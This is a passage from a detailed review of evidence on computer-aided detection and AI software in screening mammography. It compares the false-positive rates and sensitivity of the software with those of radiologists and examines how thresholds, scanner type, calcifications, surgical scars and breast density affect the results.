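Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that measured sensitivity can understate the improvement from CAD. A centre might detect 800 cancers a year, while 200 more come to light after a negative mammogram, giving a measured sensitivity of 80%. If CAD finds another 100 that would otherwise have waited for a later screening round, measured sensitivity rises to 900/1,100, or 81.8%. But those 100 cancers were also present before CAD, when the centre counted the women as healthy. Counting them as missed gives a true starting sensitivity of 800/1,100, or 72.7%, and an improvement of nine points instead of two. Levman considers Fenton's 2007 and 2011 studies the most affected.

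Both arguments are sound within their scope. They weaken the claim that CAD found no additional cancers but barely affect the finding on false positives. If Levman's centre found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, it would screen 160,000 women a year. Reclassifying 100 of them from healthy to missed cancers would change its specificity by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Nishikawa preferred studies like Freer and Ulissey's, in which the same reader judges each examination first without and then with the CAD marks. He pooled seven of them and found that CAD increased the number of cancers detected by 9.3% and the recall rate by 12.4%. The share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis fell only from 5.0% to 4.9%. So even the studies that CAD's defenders trust most show more false alarms, along with a gain in cancer detection that before-and-after studies may have been unable to measure.

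Nishikawa acknowledged that this design has its own weakness. A radiologist who knows that the marks are coming may skim the first reading, which exaggerates what the marks add. One who is taking part in a study may read with unusual care, which understates it. He praised an ingenious precaution in Gilbert's trial, where the readers knew that they would see no marks in a small share of cases.

For before-and-after studies, Nishikawa recommended comparing the size and stage of the cancers instead of their number, since cancers detected earlier should be smaller and at a lower stage. Fenton's 2011 study had done so, and the result did not favour CAD. The share of invasive cancers at stage 1 fell from 60% to 58%, and their average diameter rose from 18.6 to 19.4 millimetres, a difference that could be due to chance. The Medicare study found more early-stage cancers, so Fenton's studies had conflicting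 results on this point.

### Old software, film and misuse

Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico who used CAD, told Yee that Fenton's 2011 data were too old because the technology had improved greatly since 2006. Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast-imaging consultancy, added that newer software displayed fewer false marks and no longer had to work from film.

Fenton's team acknowledged that scanning film for the software might add noise and impair performance. They also pointed to small studies in which CAD had similar effects on film and digital images, according to MDedge.

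The results fit the complaint fairly well. The loss of specificity was three points in the earliest registry data, half a point when the data ran to 2006, and absent in Lehman's digital examinations. But images, software and radiologists' familiarity with the marks all changed over the same years, so we can't tell from these studies which was responsible. The effect may also have shrunk because the first seven facilities were unusual. Early inexperience seems the weakest of these explanations. When Fenton's team left out the first three months of CAD use at each facility in the 2007 study, the adjusted loss of specificity grew slightly. Lehman's team left out each radiologist's first year and still found no difference.

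Misuse is harder to assess, because Fenton's data showed which facilities had CAD but not how each radiologist used it. Rush blamed radiologists who looked at the marks first and the images afterwards, contrary to the approved procedure. Another radiologist, Poller, told Diagnostic Imaging that readers had to be willing to dismiss a mark as unimportant, and that the false-positive rate of biopsies at his centre had stayed at about 68% after it adopted CAD. Fenton partly agreed, suggesting to Yee that doctors in daily practice might not be using the software effectively.

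If misuse of the software in clinics caused the extra recalls, better training might have prevented many of them, but the women were still recalled. Neither misuse nor old software explains why the radiologists in Lehman's study, who had digital images and years of practice, found no more cancers with CAD than without it. Nishikawa's argument about missed cancers could partly explain this, since many of the women had annual screening and CAD had been in use for years.

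## AI reading alone: comparisons with radiologists across scanners and thresholds

The clinical studies of classic CAD tested radiologists who were using the software. Because an AI system scores each examination, researchers can test it as a reader on its own. They run it on stored mammograms of women whose outcomes are already known and compare its decisions with the ones radiologists made at the time.

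An influential early comparison, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020), tested a Google system on a representative set of British examinations and an American set with extra cancers. The system's false-positive rate was 1.2 percentage points below the readers' in the British data and 5.7 points below in the American data. Its false-negative rate was also lower, by 2.7 and 9.4 points respectively. Because it made fewer errors of both kinds, the system must have been better than the readers at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer on those images.

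The system's developers ran that test on version 1.0. Later results for other products and for a newer version of this system have varied much more.

### One product at two thresholds

In 2025 Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published nearly the opposite result. They ran Transpara 1.7.1, a commercial system from ScreenPoint Medical, on 26,693 digital mammography and 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations. The examinations dated from 2010 to 2019, and the researchers used a state registry to identify cancers diagnosed within a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). Eleven radiologists with one to 40 years of experience had read the images without AI.

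Transpara sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Chen's team could therefore draw the line in two places, counting either the elevated group alone as positive or the intermediate group as well. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives the results:

| | Radiologists | AI, elevated risk only | AI, intermediate or elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
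| **Digital mammography** | | | |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| **Tomosynthesis** | | | |
| Recall rate | 6.9% | 12.1% | 31.9% |
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 88.4% | 68.5% |

The 41.8% figure looks worst mostly because of where the team set the threshold. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated group of digital mammograms and another 7,365 in the intermediate group. By a rough calculation from the published rates, counting the intermediate group as positive caught about 30 more cancers and added more than 200 false positives for each.

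At the higher threshold, the system wrongly flagged 13.7% of healthy women, about twice the radiologists' 6.7%, and still found fewer of the cancers. No threshold would have let it match the radiologists on both measures, so on these examinations it was worse than they were at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it. The same was true for tomosynthesis.

Chen's team offered two possible reasons for the gap in specificity. The system could not take earlier examinations into account, and for tomosynthesis it processed only the slices, not the synthetic mammograms (flat images computed from the slices). The missing synthetic images can't explain the digital mammography result, where the gap was wider (7.0 percentage points, against 5.3 for tomosynthesis). The missing earlier examinations could affect both results, but the study did not test this.

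Nearly the same software has done much better elsewhere. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of 42,236 examinations in which Transpara 1.7.0, reading alone, had a specificity of 97.8% and a sensitivity of 48.6%, compared with 97.7% and 46.9% for a single radiologist. The system's false-positive rate was 2.2%, about a sixth of the rate at UCLA. A higher threshold probably accounts for much of that difference, but it can't explain why the system matched the radiologists in one study and did worse than them in the other. The women, the scanners and the radiologists also differed between the studies.

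### First screens and later screens

If software is at a disadvantage because it lacks prior mammograms, that disadvantage should disappear when the radiologist has none either. A large British study provides data to check this. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested version 1.2 of Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 whom five NHS services had screened, mostly in 2015 and 2016. Follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screen, which in Britain comes after three years.

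Overall, the system flagged 6.5% of the women and the first human readers flagged 5.5%. At women's first screens, which made up 16,104 of the total, the system flagged fewer women than the first readers did (7.1% versus 11.8%). At later screens it flagged more (about 6.4% versus 4.5%, calculated from the totals).

The system's rate hardly changed between the two groups, while the readers' rate fell by more than half. Access to prior mammograms would explain this difference. The system analyzes only the four current images, so it treats a harmless lump that hasn't changed in ten years like a new one, whereas a reader with the earlier images can dismiss it.

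The comparison is not proof, because women at their first screen differ in other ways. They are mostly younger, and nobody has yet investigated their long-standing harmless lumps. British readers may also deliberately use a lower threshold for them, since national targets allow 2.3 times as many referrals at first screens. Still, the system didn't achieve its lower rate by missing cancers, since it flagged 10.0 per 1,000 first screens and the first readers flagged 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

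Across all the women, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first readers. Both figures are low because the study included cancers that appeared up to three years after screening, some of which may have been invisible at the time. Per 1,000 women, the system flagged 1.8 more cancers than the first readers and raised eight or nine more false alarms. That is about five more false alarms for each additional cancer, a ratio many programmes would accept.

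However, the count of additional cancers should be discounted somewhat. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the cancers found at the next screen. It usually picked the correct breast, but it located the lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged and 53% of the flagged cancers found at the next screen. In the other cases, clinicians might have recalled the woman, examined the wrong spot and falsely reassured her.

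The UCLA study's single year of follow-up may have made the software look slightly worse than it was, but by far too little to explain a gap of seven percentage points. In the British data, the system's specificity was 94.3% with the full follow-up and 94.1% when Kelly's team counted only cancers found at screening, so longer follow-up reclassified about two women in every 1,000.

Kelly and colleagues call the system's specificity "noninferior" to the first readers' 95.2%, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here five percentage points. The readers' false-positive rate was 4.8%, so a system could have produced roughly twice as many false alarms and still come close to passing. This system's rate was 5.7%, about a fifth higher than the readers'. The researchers warn that differences can be hard to see in specificity but obvious in false-positive rates.

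Part of the excess arose because the team set the thresholds to favour sensitivity. They accepted more alarms because the system was meant to replace the second reader, whose alarms go to arbitration. A later analysis suggested that raising the thresholds to match the readers' specificity would reduce false alarms while keeping detection competitive. In a simulation of the system as second reader, human reads before arbitration fell by 46% and arbitration reads rose by 60%, but total reading time still fell by about a third. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that arbitrators in a companion study dismissed many of the additional alarms.

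### The scanner affects the score

Kelly's team found broadly consistent results across three scanner manufacturers, Hologic, Siemens and GE. But among Hologic scanners, the system flagged 10.9% of examinations from the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% from the older Lorad Selenia. Only 4,692 examinations came from the newer model, but that is enough to rule out chance. A buyer who checks only that a system has worked with a given manufacturer's machines could therefore see far more examinations flagged than expected.

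The Swiss study by Blum and colleagues examined this problem directly. Six screening sites used three kinds of scanner, and a commercial system, ProFound AI 3.1, gave each examination a score from 0 to 100. The team looked for the best single threshold for all the scanners, then the best threshold for each.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
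| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| **One threshold for all** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Examinations flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Examinations flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |

With a single threshold, a healthy woman was about five times as likely to get a false alarm on a Siemens or GE machine as on a Philips one. Scores from the Philips machine were still about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density, family history and other factors, so differences between the women don't explain the gap. Cancers found at screening also scored lower on the Philips machine, with a median of 28, against 75 and 74 on the other two. A threshold of 23 was therefore too high for the Philips machine and too low for the others. Setting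 a separate threshold for each machine reduced the number of flagged examinations by almost a third, and the system caught two more cancers.

A separate threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too high or too low, but not for scores that are worse at separating cancers from normal tissue. Even with its own threshold, the system missed nearly a quarter of the cancers on the Philips images, where the human readers had missed about one in 17. Blum's team suspects that the software was trained on too few Philips images. An executive of the manufacturer, iCAD, told them that the roughly six million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in image processing or in how technologists positioned the breast could also be responsible.

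The study is much better evidence about scanners than about whether software raises more false alarms than people do. The human false-positive rate of 2.6% counts only the alarms that remained after a consensus conference, whereas the AI figures count every alarm. Before the conference, at least one of the two readers had flagged 6.3% of the examinations, which is a fairer comparison with the system's 12.7%. The software still raised twice as many alarms, but its thresholds were set using the Youden index, which allows far more false alarms per cancer than a screening programme normally would.

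The researchers had too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test, so they chose the thresholds on the same examinations they used to measure performance, which favours the software. The GE threshold is based on 21 cancers, and a different 21 might have produced a noticeably different threshold.

An AI system's recall rate can change even when the scanner stays the same. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested an AI system on three years of examinations from a regional British programme. At the vendor's preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48.3% of the women, and local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled the recall rate. With a separate threshold for each software version, the system would have recalled 91% of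 the women with screen-detected cancers and 34% of those with interval cancers, so it could still recognise cancer once the thresholds suited the images.

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) related the settings of each X-ray to the accuracy of the readings. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with a 4.5-point drop in the specificity of a combination of AI algorithms, but with no detectable change in the radiologists' specificity. When the machine compressed the breast harder, the radiologists' specificity fell slightly and the software's did not. These are only associations, and because larger breasts need more exposure, the women may have differed as well as the images. But the results fit the idea that a network trained on images made in one way can respond to features that a human reader ignores.

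### A threshold from 2016 in the clinics of 2023

Kelly's team also ran their system live at two London services, with 12 screening sites between them, from November 2023 to February 2024. It processed 9,266 examinations, but its results did not affect the women's care. The researchers had set the thresholds using historical data from around 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

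The threshold had failed, but the system could still tell cancers from normal examinations. Its area under the ROC curve, measured by breast, was 0.98, the same as on the older images under the same definition of cancer.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in 2016, 6% of healthy women scored above 60, and the developers set the threshold there. By 2023 the service has new scanners that add five points to every score. Healthy women who would have scored between 55 and 60 now cross the threshold too, and if they make up another 6%, the false-positive rate doubles. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so the ROC curve is the same, and raising the threshold to 65 would restore the original results. But if only half the scanners were new, no single threshold would suit all the women, which was the problem in Switzerland.

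Kelly's team links the change to the arrival of the Selenia Dimensions scanner, and also to the human readers, who had become more specific over the years, especially at the second service. The readers' greater specificity widened the gap between people and software without affecting the software's own rate. The mix of women screened also changed, and both human and AI results varied so much from week to week that a real shift was hard to distinguish from noise.

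Resetting a threshold in a working clinic is difficult because nobody yet knows which of the flagged women have cancer, so the researchers had to use the recall rate instead. They aimed to keep the system's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations below two and a half times the number with human readers alone. After the reset, the system flagged 6.7% at the first service, exactly two points above the reader. At the second it flagged 10.0% against the reader's 4.7%, so one adjustment was not enough there.

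Relying on the recall rate to set the threshold is risky. If the rate rises because more women have cancer, raising the threshold to bring it back down will miss some of those cancers. The live test included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to measure this effect with any confidence.

For the companion study, the developers used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose its threshold, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes. But that study's test images also came from 2016. A local threshold that fits a service well can still go out of date, and a retrospective study won't reveal this if its calibration and test images come from the same period.

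### The pooled false-positive rate

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of AI reading alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. The corresponding false-positive rate is 7.6% (confidence interval 4.2% to 13.2%).

They describe a specificity above 92% as "comfortable", but whether it is depends on the country. A false-positive rate of 7.6% would be unremarkable in the United States, where the radiologists in Lehman's study had rates of about 8.5%. At the five NHS services, it would mean about 60% more false alarms than the first readers raised.

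Specificity also varied so much between the nine studies that in any one setting it could plausibly lie anywhere from about 66% to 99%. Much of this variation comes from the thresholds. Four studies used a cut-off recommended by the vendor or built into the model, and two used the Youden index. The other three set the threshold so that the system's specificity equalled a human reader's, so the pooled figure partly reflects false-positive rates that the researchers chose in advance.

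The pooled figure also doesn't show whether software does better or worse than radiologists, because the review has no matching figure for radiologists. Only three of the 14 studies in its separate analysis of ROC curves reported the area under the curve for both a radiologist and the software. The software's was higher in two (0.84 against 0.81, and 0.80 against 0.74) and much lower in the third (0.83 against 0.93).

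Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of their pooled sensitivity and specificity as very low, which seems justified. Of the 26 studies in the whole review, they judged 10 to be at high risk of bias because of how researchers had selected the women or examinations. In three, researchers had tuned the threshold on the test data. Ciurescu and colleagues also disclose weaknesses in their own search. They did not search several major databases, including Embase and the Cochrane Library, and their first pass through the titles and abstracts found only 18 of the 24 eligible studies among them. A second, broader pass recovered three, and citation searches had already found the other three. These omissions matter less than the mixture of thresholds, which would distort the average even if the search had been perfect.

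### Comparing like with like

Software can easily have a low false-positive rate if it doesn't have to find many cancers. The algorithms in a competition held by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) flagged only 1.7% of cases because their developers had tuned them for high specificity. Performance approached that of an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia only when the ten best algorithms were combined, which raised sensitivity to 67.8%.

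Matching the software's sensitivity to the readers' avoids this problem. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* matched them for 249,402 screenings in the Region of Southern Denmark. The system's specificity was then 97.5% and the first readers' 97.7%. The system flagged 3.0% of the screenings and the readers 2.8%. The system produced about 500 more false alarms, or two per 1,000 screenings, a far smaller difference than the one at UCLA.

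Even this comparison slightly favours the human readers. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the programme's readers recalled the woman, so that group includes no cancers missed by both readers and arbitration. The first readers flagged 1,252 of the screen-detected cancers and the system flagged 1,166, while for interval cancers the figures were 39 and 126. Some of that contrast follows from how the two groups are defined. Also, if the system flagged a cancer that every reader missed and that took more than two years to appear, the flag was counted as a false positive.

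The software should also be compared with human readers at the same stage of the decision. The Danish researchers compared it with first readers, as Kelly's team did for their main result. At the NHS services, the system's rate of 6.5% was one percentage point above the first readers' rate but 2.5 points above the 4.0% of women whom the services finally recalled, so the size of the gap depends on which stage is used for the comparison.

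Even at the same stage and equal sensitivity, how AI compares with radiologists depends on which radiologists they are. In a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists recalled 13.6% of women whose breasts were not dense. An AI system flagged 4.0% and found the same share of the cancers, 77.8%, though there were so few cancers that the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 94%. In women with heterogeneously dense breasts (category C), the radiologists recalled 22.2% and the system flagged 6.5%, but the system may have found fewer cancers (63.6% against 75.8%). A rate of 4% is well below that of these radiologists but slightly above that of the Danish ones.

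Giving the software and the radiologist equal information is the hardest condition to meet, because a radiologist in an established programme usually has prior mammograms and most of these systems can't use them. The unequal comparison is relevant to a clinic deciding what to buy, since it reflects how the software would work in practice, but it is almost no help in explaining why the software raises more alarms. The closest to an equal comparison is the group of 16,104 NHS first screens, where neither side had earlier images. In that group, the software flagged about 40% fewer women than the first readers, with no sign that it missed more cancers.

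## What the false positives show: calcifications, scars and dense tissue

Two readers can produce the same number of false positives but flag different women, for different reasons. Some research teams have therefore reviewed false positives individually and recorded what the image showed at each marked spot. In these reviews, AI systems produced more false positives at calcifications than in dense breast tissue, which is usually blamed.

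### How harmless tissue imitates cancer

The brightness of each point on a mammogram depends on how much of the X-ray beam is absorbed on its way through the breast. Glandular tissue absorbs more than fat. If two strands of it overlap at different depths, the beam passes through both and the image shows a bright patch, even though there is no lump. A dense breast has more strands that can overlap and more white tissue that can obscure a real tumour. Density could therefore cause both false alarms and missed cancers.

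Calcium absorbs X-rays far more strongly than soft tissue, so even tiny specks stand out. Some early cancers in the milk ducts show only as such specks. But calcium also collects in the walls of arteries, in the skin, and in fat damaged by injury or surgery. A heavily calcified artery shows as two easily recognised parallel lines, but one that has only begun to calcify may show as a broken row of specks, much like calcium in a duct. Skin calcifications can seem to lie deep in the breast because the image is flat.

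Surgical scars pull on the tissue around them, and the resulting lines can look like the spicules of a cancer. A radiologist usually knows that the woman has had an operation, whereas most software works from the images alone.

### What classic CAD marked

Most of classic CAD's marks were for masses. In the Florence test by Ciatto and colleagues, the software made 340 marks, 208 on opacities (bright patches that might be masses) and 132 on calcifications. A few of those marks were correct. Other audits, such as *False Positive Marks on Unsuspicious Screening Mammography with Computer-Aided Detection* (Mahoney and Meganathan, 2011), have focused on mammograms with nothing suspicious on them, where every mark is false. *Computer-aided detection in digital mammography* (2009) examined such mammograms from 360 women and reported an average of 1.1 false marks for masses and 0.4 for calcifications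 per examination.

The 2009 study also ran the software on each woman's next mammogram, about a year later. It marked the mammograms of 67% of the women, compared with 70% the first time, but only 12% of the marks recurred in the same place, for both masses and calcifications.

An old scar or a calcified artery doesn't vanish within a year, so if such structures had caused most of the marks, far more marks should have recurred. Many of the mass marks probably came from chance overlaps of tissue, which change each time a technologist positions and compresses the breast. Overlap explains the calcification marks less well. Those may have been borderline clusters, which a slight change in the image could push above or below the software's threshold.

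### The same number of false alarms, but different women

Tara Shahrvini, Erika Wood and colleagues at UCLA made the most direct comparison of false positives from an AI system and from radiologists. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reports that they ran Transpara 1.7.1 on 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations performed on 2,977 women between 2013 and 2017. An examination counted as positive for the software if it fell in the elevated-risk group, and for the radiologist if he or she had asked for more imaging. A positive result was false if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year.

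Of the 541 false-positive examinations, the software alone flagged 233, the radiologists alone flagged 237, and both flagged 71. The software therefore had 304 false positives and the radiologists had 308, a difference of only four. AuntMinnie gives the rates as 9.7% for AI and 9.5% for radiologists, but from these counts the software's rate would be lower. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Compares False Positives Between AI and Radiologists in DBT Screening*, which covers an earlier conference version, also reports a lower rate for AI.

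I would not read much into the near-tie, though.

Chen's larger UCLA study found that the same software had nearly twice the radiologists' false-positive rate on tomosynthesis, and Shahrvini's examinations were not a consecutive series. Shahrvini's study is therefore more useful for showing which women's examinations the software and the radiologists each misread than for comparing their false-positive rates.

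The software and the radiologists shared 71 false-positive examinations, only 13% of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 29 by chance. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) reports that both flagged the same finding in only 46 of the 71. Of those 46, 39% went on to biopsy, and 44% of the biopsies found a high-risk lesion, a growth that is not cancer but raises the chance of a later one. Shahrvini's team suggests that findings flagged by both may deserve more attention. That is plausible, but it rests on high-risk lesions found in about eight women.

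The false alarms raised by only one side differed sharply:

| | AI only | Radiologists only |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive examinations | 233 | 237 |
| Flagged findings | 932 | 315 |
| Most common finding | Benign calcifications (40%) | Masses (47%) |
| Next most common | Asymmetries (13%) | Asymmetries (19%) |
| Third most common | Benign surgical change (12%) | Indeterminate calcifications (15%) |
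| Average age | 60 | 52 |
| Dense breasts | 24% | 57% |
| Earlier breast surgery | 37% | 11% |
| Earlier breast cancer | 13% | 4% |
| Earlier breast imaging | 95% | 78% |

The software flagged about three times as many findings as the radiologists did, in almost the same number of examinations. Part of the difference arises because software marks whatever exceeds its threshold, while a radiologist who has found one good reason to recall a woman has little need to list others. But anyone using the software would have to check all of its marks, and Hall quotes a warning from Shahrvini and colleagues that AI in this form "may hinder rather than help screening performance".

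The radiologists' false alarms over calcifications mostly involved ones they could not classify, whereas the software flagged many that a radiologist would call benign. The published examples include calcified arteries, skin calcifications and the coarse deposits that form in damaged tissue. The 40% is approximate because the study did not check whether different radiologists would have classified the findings the same way.

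Other products make the same mistake. AuntMinnie's *Breast imaging AI algorithm influenced by patient characteristics* shows a healthy 59-year-old woman's mammogram, which ProFound AI 3.0 gave a score of 96. It had marked only a calcified blood vessel. RSNA shows a 67-year-old whose examination received a top score of 10 because of calcified arteries. Her breasts were almost entirely fatty, so dense tissue can't have been the cause.

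### Calcifications with and without cancer

A Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), examined what two AI systems mark on the mammograms they score highest. One system was a commercial product from Lunit, and the other was a research model from the Norwegian Computing Center. The team started with about 130,000 examinations from one hospital and selected those that both systems had placed in their top 5% of scores. They then drew 120 at random from women who had remained free of cancer for up to six years, and another 120 from women whose cancer the screening programme had found at that examination. Two radiologists recorded what was at the marked spot or, in the women with cancer, at the site of the tumour.

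| Finding | No cancer, Lunit | No cancer, research model | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications alone | 86 | 81 | 30 |
| Mass without spicules | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Spiculated mass | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Asymmetry | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Architectural distortion | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Mass or other density with calcifications | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Nothing visible | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Calcifications alone accounted for about 70% of the false alarms but only a quarter of the cancers. Two systems from different developers gave almost the same result, so it is probably not specific to one product. The long follow-up also makes it unlikely that many of the women with false alarms had an early cancer that the software detected before anyone did.

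The calcifications differed in kind from those at UCLA, however. Only about 15% of those in the Norwegian false alarms were typically benign, such as calcifications in arteries or skin. Around three quarters were amorphous, meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape. BI-RADS counts amorphous calcifications as suspicious, so flagging them is a more understandable error than flagging a calcified artery. Martiniussen and colleagues point out that they included only cases on which both systems agreed, and that radiologists may differ over what is benign.

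Both original readers had judged the mammograms of all 120 women without cancer to be normal, so the sample shows only false alarms that human readers had dismissed. Earlier mammograms may have helped those readers, since the two reviewers scored 56 of 60 examinations as normal when they had earlier mammograms and 35 of 60 when they did not.

Calcifications were again the largest group of false positives in a third set of examinations, which included extra cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reviewed 420 lesions detected by an AI system, of which 304 were false positives. Small or large calcifications made up 45% of the false positives, and asymmetries or patches of increased density made up 33%. The system was much more reliable for masses, since 92 of the 121 it marked were cancer, compared with only 16 of the 121 groups of microcalcifications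 it marked. Both proportions would be lower in ordinary screening, because fewer women have cancer.

Requiring a higher score before the software flags calcifications would remove many false positives, but the software would also miss some cancers, since calcifications were the only sign in 30 of the 120 Norwegian cancers. It would be better for the software to distinguish the types of calcification more reliably. Fine pleomorphic calcifications, which vary in shape and size, accounted for 15 of the 40 cases of calcification among the cancers, but only one of each system's false alarms. Calcifications scattered throughout the breast accounted for about a quarter of the false alarms involving calcifications and none of the cancers.

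### Scars and biopsy clips

More than a third of the women with AI-only false positives at UCLA had had breast surgery. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Johns Hopkins University, analysed 24,427 screening mammograms scored by Transpara 1.7.4-A. To measure how much surgery matters, it compared women who had had surgery with women who had only a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after a needle biopsy, and with women who had neither.

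| | Neither | Surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| False-positive rate, elevated risk only | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| False-positive rate, intermediate or elevated risk | 35.6% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Share of elevated-risk results that were cancer | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

At the higher threshold, the software's false-positive rate was more than twice as high in women with surgery or a clip as in other women. Its sensitivity was about the same in all three groups, although there were only 41 cancers in the two smaller groups. Cancer was about equally common in each group, so a higher rate of disease does not explain the extra false positives.

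Ambinder and colleagues list several ways in which a treated breast can mislead the software. Scars distort the tissue, metal clips are very bright, and gel markers can look like small masses. But the figures don't show that the clips themselves cause the false positives. Women have clips because a doctor once saw something suspicious enough to biopsy, and the software may be marking a harmless lesion that is still there. In one published example, it marked a cancer and ignored the clip in the same breast. Age may also contribute, particularly in the surgery group, who were on average eight years older than women with neither clips nor surgery. The clip group were only two years older.

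Women with surgery or a clip accounted for 21% of the examinations and about 38% of the false alarms at the higher threshold. If their false-alarm rate had matched that of the other women, the total would have fallen from 824 to about 650. Scars, clips and associated factors therefore explain roughly a fifth of this system's false alarms.

### Testing the density explanation

The most quoted evidence against AI in dense breasts comes from Duke University. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (2024), Nguyen, Ren and colleagues ran ProFound AI 3.0 on tomosynthesis examinations of 4,855 women who remained free of cancer for two years, so any examination the software flagged was a false positive. Women with extremely dense breasts had 2.8 times the odds of a false-positive score as women with almost entirely fatty breasts (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). AJMC's *Patient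 Characteristics Affect AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2024) summarised this as more false positives in people with denser breasts.

However, the 2.8 applies to ProFound's risk score, which is less relevant here than its case score. The case score gives the software's confidence that cancer is present now, while the risk score estimates the chance of a cancer within the next year. Dense breasts carry a higher risk of cancer, so a good risk score should be higher for women who have them, including the many who stay healthy. For the case score, Nguyen and colleagues highlight effects of age and race but not of density. In a follow-up, *Breast area affects the performance of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm*, the same group (Barre, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did find higher case scores in breasts with scattered dense areas than in fatty ones. Case scores rose no further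 in the two denser categories, whereas the risk score rose at every step.

Better evidence that density does cause false alarms comes from the Korean study *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which compared Lunit's software with radiologists on the same 89,855 women. It left out women who had had breast surgery, so scars can't confuse the result. The software's false-positive rate rose from 3.9% in breasts that were not dense to about 9% in extremely dense ones, and the radiologists' rate rose from 13.5% to about 25%. (The figures for extremely dense breasts are calculated from the overall totals.)

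Density evidently raised both false-positive rates. It added about 12 percentage points to the radiologists' rate and 5 to the software's, though both rates roughly doubled. The women were young, averaging 43.5 years, the radiologists recalled unusually many of them, and some of the researchers worked for Lunit, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

This makes the UCLA result less puzzling. The published percentages imply that about 56 of the AI-only false positives and 135 of the radiologist-only ones were in women with dense breasts, so the radiologists had about 79 more than the software in that group. In the other women the figures were about 177 and 102, so the software had about 75 more. The 71 shared examinations count equally for both and don't affect these differences. Density is unlikely to explain the software's extra false positives if they occur mainly in women without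 dense breasts.

Shahrvini's team suggests that AI may be better than radiologists at telling overlapping dense tissue from suspicious findings. The Korean figures are compatible with that, but the UCLA figures could have another explanation. Breasts usually become less dense with age, while arteries calcify and surgical scars accumulate. If calcifications and scars trigger the software's false alarms, most of them will be in older women with fattier breasts, regardless of how well the software handles dense tissue.

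Martiniussen and colleagues took the opposite view, that AI is less accurate in dense breasts. In their study, 40% of the women with false alarms had dense breasts, compared with 22% of the women with cancer. That comparison can't show that density causes false alarms, because it leaves out healthy women whom the software did not flag. The women with cancer were also about three years older, which would make their breasts somewhat less dense anyway.

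A much larger Norwegian study, by Marthe Larsen and colleagues, tested Transpara 2.1 on 200,000 examinations from eight centres. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest. The area can fall because healthy women score higher, which produces false alarms, or because women with cancer score lower, which produces missed cancers, so the drop alone doesn't show that density causes false positives.

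Larsen's results suggest that missed cancers were the main reason the area fell with density. The area did not differ significantly between density groups when the team counted only cancers found at screening. It fell when they included interval cancers, which rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group to 3.1 in the densest. The healthy women were the same in both calculations, so if density had greatly raised their scores, the area should have fallen in both.

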